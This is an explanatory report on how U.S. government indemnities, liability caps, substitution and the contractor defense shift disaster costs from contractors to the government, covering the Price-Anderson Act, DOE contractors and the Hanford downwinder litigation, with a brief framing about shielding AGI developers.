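# Government Indemnities and Liability Shields for Contractors in Hazardous Programs

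## How the cost of a disaster moves from contractor to government

When a private company does dangerous work for the United States government, such as making plutonium or producing a vaccine in a hurry, the government often takes over some or all of the company's liability for accidents. In some programs it promises to pay what the company owes to the people it injures. In others Congress has limited what the injured can collect, or has told them to sue the government instead. The courts have also given contractors a legal defense. A liability shield is any such rule or promise that spares a company some or all of the cost of harm it causes.

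The government has shielded contractors from the cost of disasters since at least the plutonium contracts of the Second World War, and it now does so for missiles, submarines and commercial space launch. If it gave the same protection to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as a person can, it might remove an important means of holding them to account. How much accountability would be lost depends on who paid the injured in the older programs, what the contractor still stood to lose, and who was watching its conduct.

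### Tort law and the reason to take care

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award money. In *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, a guide written for Congress, Contino and Kuersten (2023) write that tort law has at least two functions, compensating people who have been harmed and deterring others from causing more harm.

Most accident claims rest on negligence, so the injured person must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. For a few activities, such as blasting, courts apply strict liability, and the defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The difference matters after an explosion at a secret plant, because neighbors who sue in negligence have to work out what the staff did wrong from records that the company or the government holds. Strict liability also gives a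 company reason to ask whether it should do the work at all, or do it so close to a town, since it is liable for the harm it causes even if it operates carefully.

Whether liability deters a company from taking a risk depends partly on how the cost of a precaution compares with the loss it would save the company. Suppose a rocket-fuel plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would do $2 billion of damage, for an expected loss of $2 million a year. A monitoring system that costs $500,000 a year and halves the chance of an explosion would prevent $1 million a year in expected harm, so a company that bears the full cost of the harm will buy it. But if the company owns only $500 million, it cannot lose more than that. Its own expected loss is $500,000 a year, and the system would save it only $250,000, so it will not buy the system. Economists call a company judgment-proof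 when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Tort law therefore deters large disasters imperfectly even where no liability shield exists.

### When the government is the defendant

Sovereign immunity, the doctrine that nobody may sue a government without its consent, kept the United States out of ordinary tort suits until the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) of 1946. Before then an injured person could only ask Congress for a private bill, a law awarding money to a particular claimant, and the Congress of 1939–40 considered more than 1,700 of them. The Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' torts in federal court, without a jury, and mostly under the law of the state where the tort took place. Two exceptions matter for hazardous programs. The discretionary function exception bars claims over decisions that involve policy judgment, unless an employee broke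 a specific, mandatory rule; as Contino and Kuersten note, the government has used it to defeat claims over radiation, asbestos and Agent Orange. The combatant activities exception bars claims arising from military combat activities in wartime. The Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972) that the Act does not allow strict liability claims for ultrahazardous activity, so people who sue the government over an explosion have to prove fault.

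The Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover independent contractors. Most courts treat a contractor as a federal employee only if the government has the power to supervise its daily operations and control the physical details of its work. Someone injured by an ordinary contractor must therefore sue the contractor, usually under state law, unless a liability shield changes that rule.

### Plants that the government owns and companies run

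Much of the hazardous work takes place in government-owned, contractor-operated facilities, including most of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The government owns the site and equipment, and a private firm or university runs the facility under contract. If an accident happens, the contractor can truthfully point out that the government chose the site and set the mission, and the government can reply that the contractor was running the facility at the time.

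The usual contract for such work is a cost-reimbursement contract, under which the government pays the contractor's allowable costs and, in most versions, a fee. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Cost-Reimbursement Contracts* (2026), part of the government's purchasing rulebook, confined these contracts to work that an agency cannot define well enough, or cost accurately enough, to set a fixed price. The same rules state that a fee fixed at the start gives the contractor "only a minimum incentive to control costs". The Trump administration has since tried to narrow the use of these contracts through an April 2026 executive order, which tells agencies to prefer fixed prices and to notify their heads, and sometimes get approval, before using anything else. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026)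 lists exceptions for emergencies and for research and development on major systems, a category that includes many of the most dangerous contracts.

The costs the government reimburses can include those of accidents. The government reimburses the premiums for insurance it requires the contractor to carry. Under a standard clause, it also reimburses what the contractor owes injured outsiders beyond what that insurance covers.

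### One accident, four routes

Suppose the government owns the rocket-fuel plant and the invented company operates it. A tank explodes because the crew skipped an inspection that a federal safety rule required. The explosion does $2 billion of damage to the town. The company has $200 million of insurance and $500 million of its own. With no shield, the townspeople sue the company, win, and collect $700 million, which bankrupts the company and leaves them $1.3 billion short. The table compares that result with the four ways liability can move, ignoring lawyers' fees. In the last row, the crew did its job, and the tank exploded instead because government drawings left out a relief valve.

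| Route | Who is sued | Who pays | Contractor's loss | Shortfall for the injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Contractor | Insurer $200 million, contractor $500 million | Everything it owns | $1.3 billion |
| Indemnity | Contractor | Insurer $200 million, government $1.8 billion | None of its own assets | None, if Congress provides the money |
| Cap at $500 million | Contractor | Insurer $200 million, contractor $300 million | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
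| Substitution | United States | Government $2 billion, or nobody if an FTCA exception applies | None | None, or $2 billion |
| Defense (faulty government drawings) | Contractor | Nobody | None | $2 billion |

An **indemnity** is a promise to pay another party's liability to third parties, who can still sue that party. The standard clause for cost-reimbursement work, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Insurance-Liability to Third Persons* (1996), covers death, injury and property damage even when the contractor's negligence caused them. In return, the contractor must let government lawyers take charge of an uninsured case if they ask to.

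The promise depends on Congress having appropriated enough money, and the clause disclaims any suggestion that Congress will supply more later. If the money runs out, the contractor still owes the judgment. The clause also excludes harm that results from willful misconduct or lack of good faith by senior managers, including whoever runs the plant. The Energy Department's equivalent, *Insurance—Litigation and Claims* (2013), goes further and bars reimbursement where a company's managers failed to use prudent business judgment. These exclusions protect the Treasury and give managers a reason to be careful, but they can hurt the townspeople. If the plant manager had ordered the crew to fake the inspection, the government could refuse to reimburse the contractor, and the townspeople would be back to collecting $700 million.

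**Cap.** A cap limits the total that injured people can recover. On its own, it shifts no cost to the government, and the injured bear any losses above the limit. A $500 million cap saves the invented company $200 million, because the company could never have paid the full bill. A company with $10 billion would have paid everything the insurer did not, so the same cap would save it $1.5 billion at the town's expense. Congress can reduce the loss to the injured by combining a cap with an indemnity or a common fund, as it did for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act.

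Under **substitution**, a statute makes the United States the only permitted defendant in place of the contractor. Federal employees already have this protection for torts they commit in the course of their work. It applies even when an FTCA exception defeats the claim against the government, which leaves some victims with no remedy. Congress can extend similar treatment to contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) cites atomic weapons testing as a case where Congress has barred suits against them.

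Whether the town can recover damages depends on what went wrong. The skipped inspection broke a mandatory rule, so the claim should survive, and the money would come from a standing appropriation without a further vote. The payment would be nearly four times the roughly $525 million that the government paid on all FTCA claims in fiscal 2022. If the complaint were instead that officials chose to store rocket fuel near houses because the site was cheap, the discretionary function exception would probably defeat the claim.

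**Defense.** A contractor may also persuade a court to dismiss the claim, usually on the ground that federal law preempts (displaces) the state tort law behind it. The best-known version of this defense, from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), protects a contractor sued over a design the government approved. In the relief-valve case, the company would probably win if it had warned the government of any danger it knew about. The townspeople could then sue the United States, but choosing a design is very likely a discretionary function, which would bar that claim too.

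The defense would not help with the skipped inspection. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a six-justice Supreme Court majority wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do the very thing the suit challenges. A company whose crew ignored its instructions cannot meet that test, so the first row of the table would apply again.

### The case for protection and the worry about it

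Governments usually justify these protections by saying that insurers will not cover the risk and that firms will not take the work without cover. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined both claims by interviewing five large defense contractors and four insurers.

GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2024) provides fairly strong evidence that private insurance for these programs is limited. Insurers exclude nuclear work and generally decline what contracts call unusually hazardous risks. They also do not expect to cover classified programs, because they cannot see the information needed to price the risk and mostly do not want security clearances. Only about 25 insurers serve this market, and they split each large policy among themselves; in one example, the shares ranged from 2 to 17.5 percent. Nobody, including the government, can consistently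 estimate how likely a catastrophe is or what it would cost. The evidence is somewhat circular, though, because insurers also told GAO that they consider whether the government has indemnified a contractor before deciding how much coverage to offer. Decades of government protection have therefore helped shape the market that officials observe.

The claim that firms would refuse the work is harder to judge because it comes mainly from the firms. One contractor on the Virginia-class submarine held back orders for parts with long delivery times while it negotiated an indemnity with the Navy. That is better evidence than an interview, but holding back orders is also a good way to bargain. On a hypersonic missile program, contractors facing a similar delay went ahead with the less hazardous tasks.

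The standard worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. In the earlier example of the monitoring system that cost $500,000 a year, a company with a full indemnity would lose none of its own assets in an explosion, so it would gain nothing by halving the chance of one. Under cost reimbursement, however, the company may not have to pay for the monitoring system either, because the government pays if it accepts the expense as allowable. The contractor then has little financial reason to favor or resist safety measures. The remaining influences are its fee, its hope of keeping the contract, its reputation, and whatever supervision the government provides. The purchasing rules require an agency to have the staff to watch a cost-reimbursement contractor, but the stated aim of that surveillance is efficiency and cost control, so the agency needs separate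 inspectors for safety.

Officials disagree about how much of the loss a contractor should bear. When the Navy considered indemnities in 2021 and 2022 for missiles carried on submarines, its officials thought the standard clauses did too little to hold contractors accountable for malfeasance, and they negotiated stricter terms with three of the four companies. Air Force lawyers told GAO that withdrawing protection because of junior employees' misconduct could defeat the purpose of an indemnity, since it would leave the company exposed to the catastrophic losses the government had agreed to cover.

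## The Price-Anderson Act and its two systems of nuclear indemnity

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what companies can owe the public after a nuclear accident and arranges in advance for claims to be paid up to that limit. Owners of commercial power reactors pay for one another's accidents through a shared insurance scheme. The Department of Energy (DOE) pays for accidents at the laboratories and weapons plants that contractors run for it.

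### Why companies wanted the Act

Until 1954 the federal government had a monopoly on nuclear material, and the companies that handled it worked under government contracts that often included an indemnity. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under a federal license, but a utility that built one would have no such contract. Insurers had almost no record of reactor accidents on which to base premiums. By 1957 they had pooled their capacity and could offer about $60 million in coverage per reactor. A study that year for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran and licensed nuclear work, estimated the property damage from the worst accident it considered at $7 billion.

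Manufacturers also worried that neighbors who could not collect from a bankrupt utility might sue whoever had built the reactor. Those already working for the government were unhappy with their protection. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under The Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021) recounts how a Westinghouse vice president told Congress in 1956 that the company's indemnities for naval nuclear work depended on available funds, did not cover liabilities that arose after the work ended, and left out its suppliers. Brown wrote the history for a group of DOE contractors who wanted Congress to renew the Act, so it presents the companies' fears much as they described them. Still, a $60 million policy would have covered less than 1 percent of a $7 billion loss.

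The 1957 Act required a utility to buy the available private insurance, and the government added $500 million. The Act capped everyone's combined liability at the total, $560 million. The Commission could also give its own contractors a $500 million indemnity. Congress wanted to guarantee money for the public and to encourage the industry by limiting its liability. Those aims conflict in a very large accident, because the limit helps a company only when the damage exceeds the money the Act guarantees.

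### Commercial reactors

For large reactors, two layers of private money have since replaced the government's $500 million. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the owner of each plant site must first buy the most liability insurance available, currently $500 million. A single pool of companies, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor licensing in the 1970s, puts the average 2025 premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million.

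Reactor owners pay into the second layer only if an accident causes more than $500 million in damage. The owners of all 95 large reactors in the country then owe equal shares of the excess, up to $158.0 million per reactor. These payments, called retrospective premiums, can total $15.0 billion. If that is too little, the owners owe a 5 percent surcharge, which raises the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor. Including the first policy, the industry's liability is capped at about $16.3 billion. The NRC must next adjust the premiums for inflation by 2028.

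After an accident, every owner pays the same premium per reactor, including the owner of the reactor that failed. A company with 20 reactors would owe about $3.3 billion for an accident at someone else's plant, while a company whose only reactor melted down would owe $165.9 million. An owner's contribution therefore depends on how many reactors it has, and hardly at all on how carefully it ran them. The owner at fault also bears the loss of its own reactor, because the Act covers only liability to others.

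The Act also protects anyone else whom a court might hold liable. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) recounts a hypothetical case that the Senate considered in 1957, in which an airliner with a badly maintained engine crashes into a reactor. The reactor's neighbors could draw on the Act's money, and the Act would protect the airline too.

Reactors below 100 megawatts are still covered under roughly the 1957 arrangement. The owner buys between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, and the government covers damage above that amount, up to a total of $560 million. Congress has never adjusted that total for inflation.

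### Contractors of the Department of Energy

The Department of Energy (DOE) indemnifies the companies that run its laboratories against nuclear liability and charges them nothing for it. Under *Nuclear Indemnification of DOE Contractors*, part of its purchasing rules, the department normally neither requires nor permits them to buy private coverage. It pays from the first dollar, up to $16.6 billion for an accident in the United States. That amount also caps what the contractor and everyone else can owe, and the contractor's approved legal costs count toward it.

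This promise is firmer than the standard reimbursement clause, which applies only while appropriated money lasts. The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, which contains the Act's main provisions, lets the department take on the obligation before Congress has appropriated any money for it. Until 1988 the department could choose whether to indemnify a contractor. Since then it has had to indemnify every contractor whose work carries a risk of public liability, the Act's term for legal liability to others arising from a nuclear incident.

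Companies that never dealt with the department may benefit too. The Cotter Corporation bought radioactive waste that a government contractor had produced and another private company had later owned. When people sued Cotter over its handling of the waste, it asked the government to cover its settlements and legal costs. The department argued that the link to government work was too weak. According to the National Law Review, a federal appeals court took a broad view in February 2025 of when a company can use an indemnity agreement it did not sign.

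### A $20 billion accident under each system

Suppose an accident does $20 billion of damage to the public, first at a large commercial reactor and then at a DOE plant.

| Source of money | Commercial reactor | DOE contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurer | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| Owners of all 95 large reactors | $15.8 billion | Nothing |
| Department of Energy | Nothing | $16.6 billion |
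| Left for Congress to decide | $3.7 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Share that falls on the company at fault | $165.9 million for each reactor it owns | Nothing |

The totals are close, but the reactor owners would need more than six years to pay in full. The NRC cannot collect more than $24.7 million a year per reactor in retrospective premiums, or about $2.3 billion a year from the whole industry. To pay claims sooner, the NRC can ask Congress for an advance or, if Congress approves, borrow from the Treasury. The owners then repay the money with interest through their premiums.

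In both accidents, a federal judge would ration the available money. Once the court finds that claims may exceed the cap, payments cannot exceed 15 percent of the capped amount without its approval. The plan for distributing the rest must reserve money for illnesses that may appear years later. The President then has 90 days to send Congress a proposal for compensating everyone in full. In the Act, Congress committed itself to take whatever action it finds necessary, but it set aside no money, and one Congress cannot force a later one to spend. It also left open the possibility of a new tax on reactor owners.

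### What the injured have to prove

State tort law governs most nuclear claims, so someone harmed by a small release may have to prove negligence. In 1966 Congress feared that disputes over negligence could delay valid claims for years after a major accident. Many people opposed replacing state law with a new federal tort, so Congress instead had the companies waive certain defenses in advance.

The waiver applies only to an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," meaning a severe release that the NRC or DOE has formally found to meet set criteria. In such a case, the injured person has to prove only that the accident caused the harm. The company cannot argue that it was careful, that the claimant was careless, or that it is immune as a charity or a public body. It also cannot invoke a filing deadline against someone who sues within three years of when they could reasonably have known of the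 injury and its cause.

The waiver's reach depends largely on where the agencies set the threshold. The NRC found that the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not qualify. As of 2021, Brown knew of no other case in which either agency had ruled on the question, so the waiver had not yet helped anyone.

Congress broadened the Act in 1988 so that a lawsuit over a nuclear incident of any size goes to federal court if the defendant or the agency asks. The judge in one of these "public liability actions" still applies the law of the state where the accident happened, unless that law conflicts with the Act. Putting the cases in one court avoids repeated trials and makes it easier to divide a limited fund fairly, but it also takes the choice of court away from the plaintiffs.

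The 1988 amendments bar punitive damages against anyone whose liability the United States has agreed to pay. Without the bar, taxpayers could end up paying those damages. But the bar also prevents a jury from punishing an indemnified DOE contractor for a nuclear accident, however badly the company behaved. The bar's wording does not appear to protect the owner of a large commercial reactor, because insurers and other reactor owners fund the compensation in that case.

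### Gross negligence and willful misconduct

The Department of Energy's indemnity applies even if the contractor caused the accident through gross negligence or willful misconduct, as the department told Congress in 2023. The standard clause for cost-reimbursement contracts, by contrast, excludes willful misconduct by senior managers.

The broader coverage protects the injured, but it leaves open whether the government, after paying them, should be able to recover the money from the contractor, a right called subrogation. Supporters began pressing for this right in 1985, when DOE's aging plants were drawing criticism for environmental and safety problems, but the Senate substituted civil penalties and tougher criminal penalties. In 2005 a House committee proposed a narrower version that would have let the Attorney General recover money only for intentional misconduct, but Congress dropped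 that too. Under either proposal the government would have paid the injured first, so the main argument for rejecting them is that contractors might have refused the work.

Contractors told Congress that they would refuse to work without the Act's protection, and a lapse in the law tested that claim. DOE's authority to sign new indemnities under the Act expired on August 1, 1987. For just over a year, it could offer only a weaker indemnity under Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute for national defense contracts. The University of California signed anyway for the Los Alamos, Livermore and Berkeley laboratories, and the operators of the Nevada Test Site and Brookhaven also renewed. General Electric turned down a contract for a nuclear power system. At least some contractors would therefore accept less protection than they had asked for, but they still had an indemnity and could reasonably expect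 Congress to restore the stronger one. Congress did so in 1988 and covered the contracts signed during the lapse.

### The challenge to the cap

People living near planned reactors in North and South Carolina challenged the cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). They argued that $560 million might cover only a fraction of the losses from a serious accident, and that Congress had therefore deprived them of compensation without due process of law. A federal district judge agreed, and also found that the cap encouraged carelessness and unfairly made the neighbors bear the burden of something that benefited society as a whole.

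The Supreme Court reversed his decision. It first held that the neighbors could sue before any accident had happened, because Duke probably would not have built the plants without the Act, and the plants would warm nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation. But Chief Justice Warren Burger treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which needs only a rational purpose, and he accepted that encouraging private nuclear power was one. He thought the amount was reasonable given the low odds of a major accident and Congress's commitment to act if the money ran out. The Act also gave the neighbors an assured fund and a waiver of defenses in exchange for the right to sue a utility for all their losses, which might have yielded very little money.

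Burger answered the concern about carelessness by saying that the cap left reactor licensing as rigorous as before, and that the utility itself would suffer perhaps the largest losses in an accident. The second point is fair for a company that owns its reactor, but it has much less force for a DOE contractor, which works in a government-owned plant.

### Renewals to 2065

Congress gave the Act an expiry date and has extended it five times, most recently in 2024. The date affects only new reactors and contracts, since existing ones keep their coverage after it passes.

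The sums grew at most of these renewals. In 1975 Congress introduced retrospective premiums of $2 million to $5 million per reactor, so that the industry would gradually take over from the government. The 1988 amendments raised the maximum premium to $63 million, which lifted the cap for reactors from about $715 million to about $7.3 billion. The limit for DOE contractors, which had stayed at $500 million, rose to the same level. The department's 2023 report gives their new limit as $9.43 billion, but $63 million from each of the roughly 110 reactors then running comes to about $7 billion, so Brown's lower figure fits better. In 2005 Congress raised the premium to $95.8 million and set the contractors' limit at $10 billion. The other increases were adjustments for inflation.

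The 2024 law extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065, and raised the limit for DOE accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion. DOE had asked Congress to keep the indemnity, saying it was cost-effective and had no adequate alternative. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), which represents DOE contractors, wrote that companies would be "extremely reluctant" to do even vital nuclear work without it. Supporters of the Act also say it compensates people faster and more reliably than ordinary lawsuits.

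Critics regard the cap as a subsidy because it lowers the industry's insurance costs and spares it part of the cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, for example, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

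Supporters are probably right that most victims would do better under the Act than by suing one utility, since few companies could pay $16 billion alone. That advantage comes from the fund, which Congress could keep while removing the cap. Companies would then have to pay whatever the fund did not cover, until they ran out of assets. Finland, Germany, Japan and Switzerland set no limit on nuclear liability.

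The length of the latest extension may matter more than its terms. Congress debated making contractors repay the government when it considered renewing the Act in the 1980s and again before 2005. It can reopen the question at any time, but it faces no renewal deadline until 2065, and the agencies' next required report on the Act is not due until 2061.

### Reactors that DOE authorizes itself

Some new reactors do not fall clearly under either system. In 2025 the Department of Energy (DOE) started a Reactor Pilot Program and chose ten companies to build test reactors outside the national laboratories. In its request for applications, quoted by Utility Dive, DOE said the companies would not need an NRC license. In June and July 2026 DOE announced that reactors built by Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics and Aalo Atomics had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction.

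The department's public summary of the program leaves out how it indemnifies these companies. They most likely count as DOE contractors. The Act requires the department to indemnify anyone whose work under a DOE contract carries nuclear risk and falls outside the NRC's system. The department reads "contract" to include any contractual arrangement it uses to secure a direct benefit. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a nonprofit that supports nuclear power, describes the companies' agreements as contracts with DOE, under a safety standard that covers facilities built and run for the department's account. It is unclear whether a company testing a product it hopes to sell gives the department a direct benefit.

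If DOE indemnifies the company, the company has up to $16.6 billion of federal coverage and probably doesn't have to buy insurance. If the NRC licensed the same reactor at under 100 megawatts, the owner would have to buy a policy, and liability would be capped at $560 million. The neighbors would have far more money to draw on under the DOE system, and the company would have less of its own money at stake.

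### Who has paid and who was watching

No accident has come near either limit. Three Mile Island produced the most claims under the Act, with payments of about $71 million in current dollars. Private insurance has been enough for every commercial accident so far. DOE had paid only about $1.5 million by the 1988 renewal. It has since paid about $78 million to settle claims over the Fernald uranium plant in Ohio, and claims over the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado settled for more.

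A reactor owner that causes an accident can still lose its plant and its license, on top of the premiums. A DOE contractor can lose its fee and its contract, and since 1988 it has faced civil penalties for breaking safety rules. The NRC oversees commercial owners and operates no reactors itself, whereas DOE oversees contractors whose missions it sets and whose accidents it pays for. In the pilot program, DOE was also working to a deadline, because a 2025 executive order set the goal of three reactors reaching criticality by July 4, 2026. DOE's safety standard calls for it to finish reviewing each main safety document within 45 days of accepting it.

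## Hanford from the one-dollar contract to the downwinder lawsuits

The Hanford plant in southeastern Washington State made the plutonium for the atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945. The chemical company DuPont built the plant and ran it until 1946, when General Electric took over. Both companies agreed to work without profit, and the government agreed to indemnify them. The plant released radioactive iodine over the surrounding farms and towns, mostly in its first two years. Thousands of people who had lived downwind later sued the companies. The litigation lasted about 25 years, and the government paid for the companies' defense throughout.

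### A fee of one dollar

The government wanted DuPont because it lacked the expertise and resources to run such a plant itself, according to *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation*, a 2008 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. DuPont refused at first and was still reluctant in November 1942. General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb program, then told its executives that the bomb could affect the outcome of the war and that the President wanted to go ahead. The Nuclear Museum quotes Crawford Greenewalt, later DuPont's president, as saying that it then became a question of patriotic duty.

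DuPont insisted on a fee of only one dollar. The government paid all the costs of the $350 million plant, including the salaries of the DuPont staff who worked on it. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the company did not receive its dollar until years after the war because closing out the contract took so long.

A company working for a dollar has no profit to offset a large loss, and the Hanford job was unusually risky. *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* describes a plan for three reactors, a uranium fuel factory and two huge chemical plants, which DuPont had begun on the basis of an informal letter. Ordinary insurance did not cover the hazards, so companies in the bomb program often asked for and got indemnities. Brown explains that many of these covered any loss arising from the work, though they were generally limited to the dangers of nuclear materials and mostly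 depended on available funds.

The government routinely indemnified operators in the nuclear program, regardless of their fees. GAO's *Managing DOE* (1994) found that DOE and its predecessors had written clauses into their operating contracts requiring the government to pay for lawsuits. In the early 1990s DOE was still paying to defend the University of California over the Los Alamos laboratory and Union Carbide over Oak Ridge. DuPont had taken an ordinary fixed fee, on top of its costs, for a munitions contract in 1940.

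### A wartime promise enforced in 2004

In a 1940 contract, DuPont agreed to build and run a plant in Morgantown, West Virginia, that made chemicals for munitions. The government promised to cover any loss "of any kind whatsoever" arising from the work, including injuries to outsiders and the cost of litigation. The only exception was for losses caused by the personal failure of DuPont's officers, or of the people directing the whole plant, to act in good faith or with their usual care, so the government would cover losses caused by an ordinary worker's mistake.

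The contract ended in 1946. In 1984 the Environmental Protection Agency told DuPont that it planned to list the site for cleanup under Superfund, a 1980 law that can make former operators pay. DuPont spent about $1.32 million on lawyers and consultants and asked the government to reimburse it.

The government argued that nobody in 1940 could have had such a law in mind. It also relied on the Anti-Deficiency Act, which bars agencies from promising money that Congress has not appropriated. A trial judge agreed with the second argument and rejected the claim. On appeal, Judge Michel (2004), in *E.I. Du Pont de Nemours and Company, Inc. v. United States*, ruled for DuPont. He reasoned that a promise to cover any expense whatsoever includes unforeseen expenses. The promise was also valid, because the Contract Settlement Act of 1944 had freed agencies from the usual limits when they closed out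 war contracts, and the 1946 settlement had preserved the indemnity. Neither side could find a copy of that settlement, so the trial judge had inferred its terms from standard forms and similar contracts.

The War Department had used the same language in its standard form for ending war contracts, so other companies could make similar claims. Later in 2004, the same court let Ford recover cleanup costs under a 1941 bomber contract in *Ford Motor Company v. United States*, with Judge Newman (2004) writing the opinion. In *Shell Oil Company v. United States*, the court required the government to honor its wartime contracts for aviation fuel.

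These companies had a statute authorizing their indemnities, which a contractor today might lack. Michel did not question the trial judge's view that an open-ended indemnity is void unless a statute authorizes it. DuPont won because Congress had passed such a statute in 1944. Nuclear contractors now have the Price-Anderson Act, but a company in a new field without such a statute could find that a similar promise signed by an official is void.

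### The iodine releases

Hanford made plutonium by irradiating pieces of uranium, called slugs, in a reactor and then dissolving them to extract the plutonium. The process also produced iodine-131, which escaped into the air. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, so the operators could reduce the release by letting the slugs cool longer before dissolving them. Another 40 days of cooling would leave about one thirty-second as much iodine-131, but would also delay the plutonium.

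The University of Chicago scientists who designed the process knew that iodine-131 could be harmful. They limited the thyroid dose for someone in continuous contact with it to one rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a day and approved operating procedures meant to stay within their limits. But the government kept ordering more plutonium, which often left too little time for cooling. GE later asked for longer cooling times, and the Atomic Energy Commission refused.

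GE asked to take more care, but the agency that would have to pay for any harm overruled it, which does not fit the usual worry about moral hazard. DuPont's record is less clear, and the releases were largest in its time. DOE later estimated that 88 percent of Hanford's iodine emissions occurred between 1944 and 1946. Better technology had reduced them by the 1950s.

The iodine settled on pastures, and cows passed it into their milk. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Hanford downwinders legal battle is closing*, children who drank the milk were most at risk because iodine concentrates in the thyroid.

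In 1949 the government deliberately released radioactive gases from Hanford in a test called the Green Run, named for its "green" fuel, which had cooled for less time than usual. The Nuclear Museum's *Karen Dorn Steele's Interview* describes how Steele, a reporter for The Spokesman-Review in Spokane, uncovered the test by requesting government documents. Anyone who sued the government over the decision to conduct the test would probably have faced the discretionary function exception.

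The government kept what it knew about the danger secret until it declassified a report in 1986, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Our View*. The next year DOE began a study to estimate how much radiation people had received. In 1990 the study's expert panel published its first estimates and disclosed that Hanford had released large quantities of radioactive material.

### Fifteen years to a trial

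The first large group of downwinders sued on August 6, 1990. Congress created a compensation program that year for people downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests, but Hanford's neighbors had to go to court. Because their claims were public liability actions under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal judge heard them together and applied Washington State's tort law. According to the trade newsletter WC Monitor, defense lawyers put the number of plaintiffs at up to 5,000, while the plaintiffs' side put it at about 3,550.

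The two sides spent much of the first decade arguing over how much radiation a plaintiff had to have received. The trial court dismissed people who could not show that Hanford had at least doubled their risk of illness. If a dose exactly doubles the risk, half the exposed people who fall ill would have fallen ill anyway, so a smaller dose is probably not the cause of any particular illness. But this test is the same for everyone with a given dose, even though a person's medical history may make radiation a more likely cause. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit revived the dismissed claims. In a related case that year, it ruled that people who were not yet ill could not recover the cost of medical monitoring.

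Tom Foulds, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, discovered that the judge had a conflict of interest and asked for his removal, and the judge left the case, according to Archives West's *Hanford Litigation Office records, approximately 1950-2015*.

His successor, William Fremming Nielsen, arranged a bellwether trial, in which a jury decides a few representative claims so that both sides can judge what the others are worth. The lawyers chose twelve plaintiffs' claims, but six failed before trial. Nielsen had already ruled that the companies were strictly liable, so the jury had to decide only whether Hanford's iodine had caused each illness and how much to award.

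### Six plaintiffs before a jury

The trial began in April 2005. The jury heard 14 days of evidence and deliberated for four.

| Plaintiff | Illness | Jury's decision | On appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Stanton | Thyroid cancer | $227,508 | Upheld |
| Gloria Wise | Thyroid cancer | $317,251 | Upheld |
| Shannon Rhodes | Thyroid cancer that her doctors believed had spread to her lungs | No verdict; a second jury found for the companies in November 2005 | Upheld |
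| Wanda Buckner | Underactive thyroid | For the companies | New trial ordered |
| Shirley Carlisle | Underactive thyroid | For the companies | New trial ordered |
| Kathryn Goldbloom | Underactive thyroid | For the companies | New trial ordered |

The two plaintiffs who won had relatively large estimated doses. Rhodes had received between 2.3 and 17 rads. Studies of exposed populations had firmly linked radiation to thyroid disease only at 100 rads or more, though some suggested an effect at 40. None of the six plaintiffs had received more than 100 rads, so their experts had to argue that smaller doses were also harmful. To win, each plaintiff also had to convince the jury that they would not have become ill without Hanford's radiation. The plaintiffs had wanted an easier test, requiring only that the radiation be a substantial factor in their illness.

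A federal health study had already weakened the plaintiffs' position. The Centers for Disease Control spent more than $20 million on it and reported in 1999 that it had found no increase in thyroid disease among people who had lived downwind as children during the releases. Such a study can miss harm to a small number of people with high doses, so it does not show that the jury was wrong about Stanton and Wise. But it is fairly strong evidence that Hanford did not cause most of the illnesses in the lawsuit.

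Buckner, Carlisle and Goldbloom won new trials because of how the companies' lawyers had tried to discredit their main medical witness. The lawyers had persuaded Nielsen to exclude another expert's testimony on low doses as too speculative, then used that expert's deposition to make the medical witness look unreliable. Nielsen had also stopped the witness from telling the jury about his published research on iodine and thyroid cells.

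The jury never learned that the government would pay any award. The plaintiffs wanted to tell the jury, but Nielsen excluded the evidence, as courts generally do with evidence of insurance or indemnity, and the Ninth Circuit upheld his decision.

### The companies' claim to immunity

On appeal, the companies argued that the government contractor defense from *Boyle* shielded them from any liability because they had run Hanford for the government.

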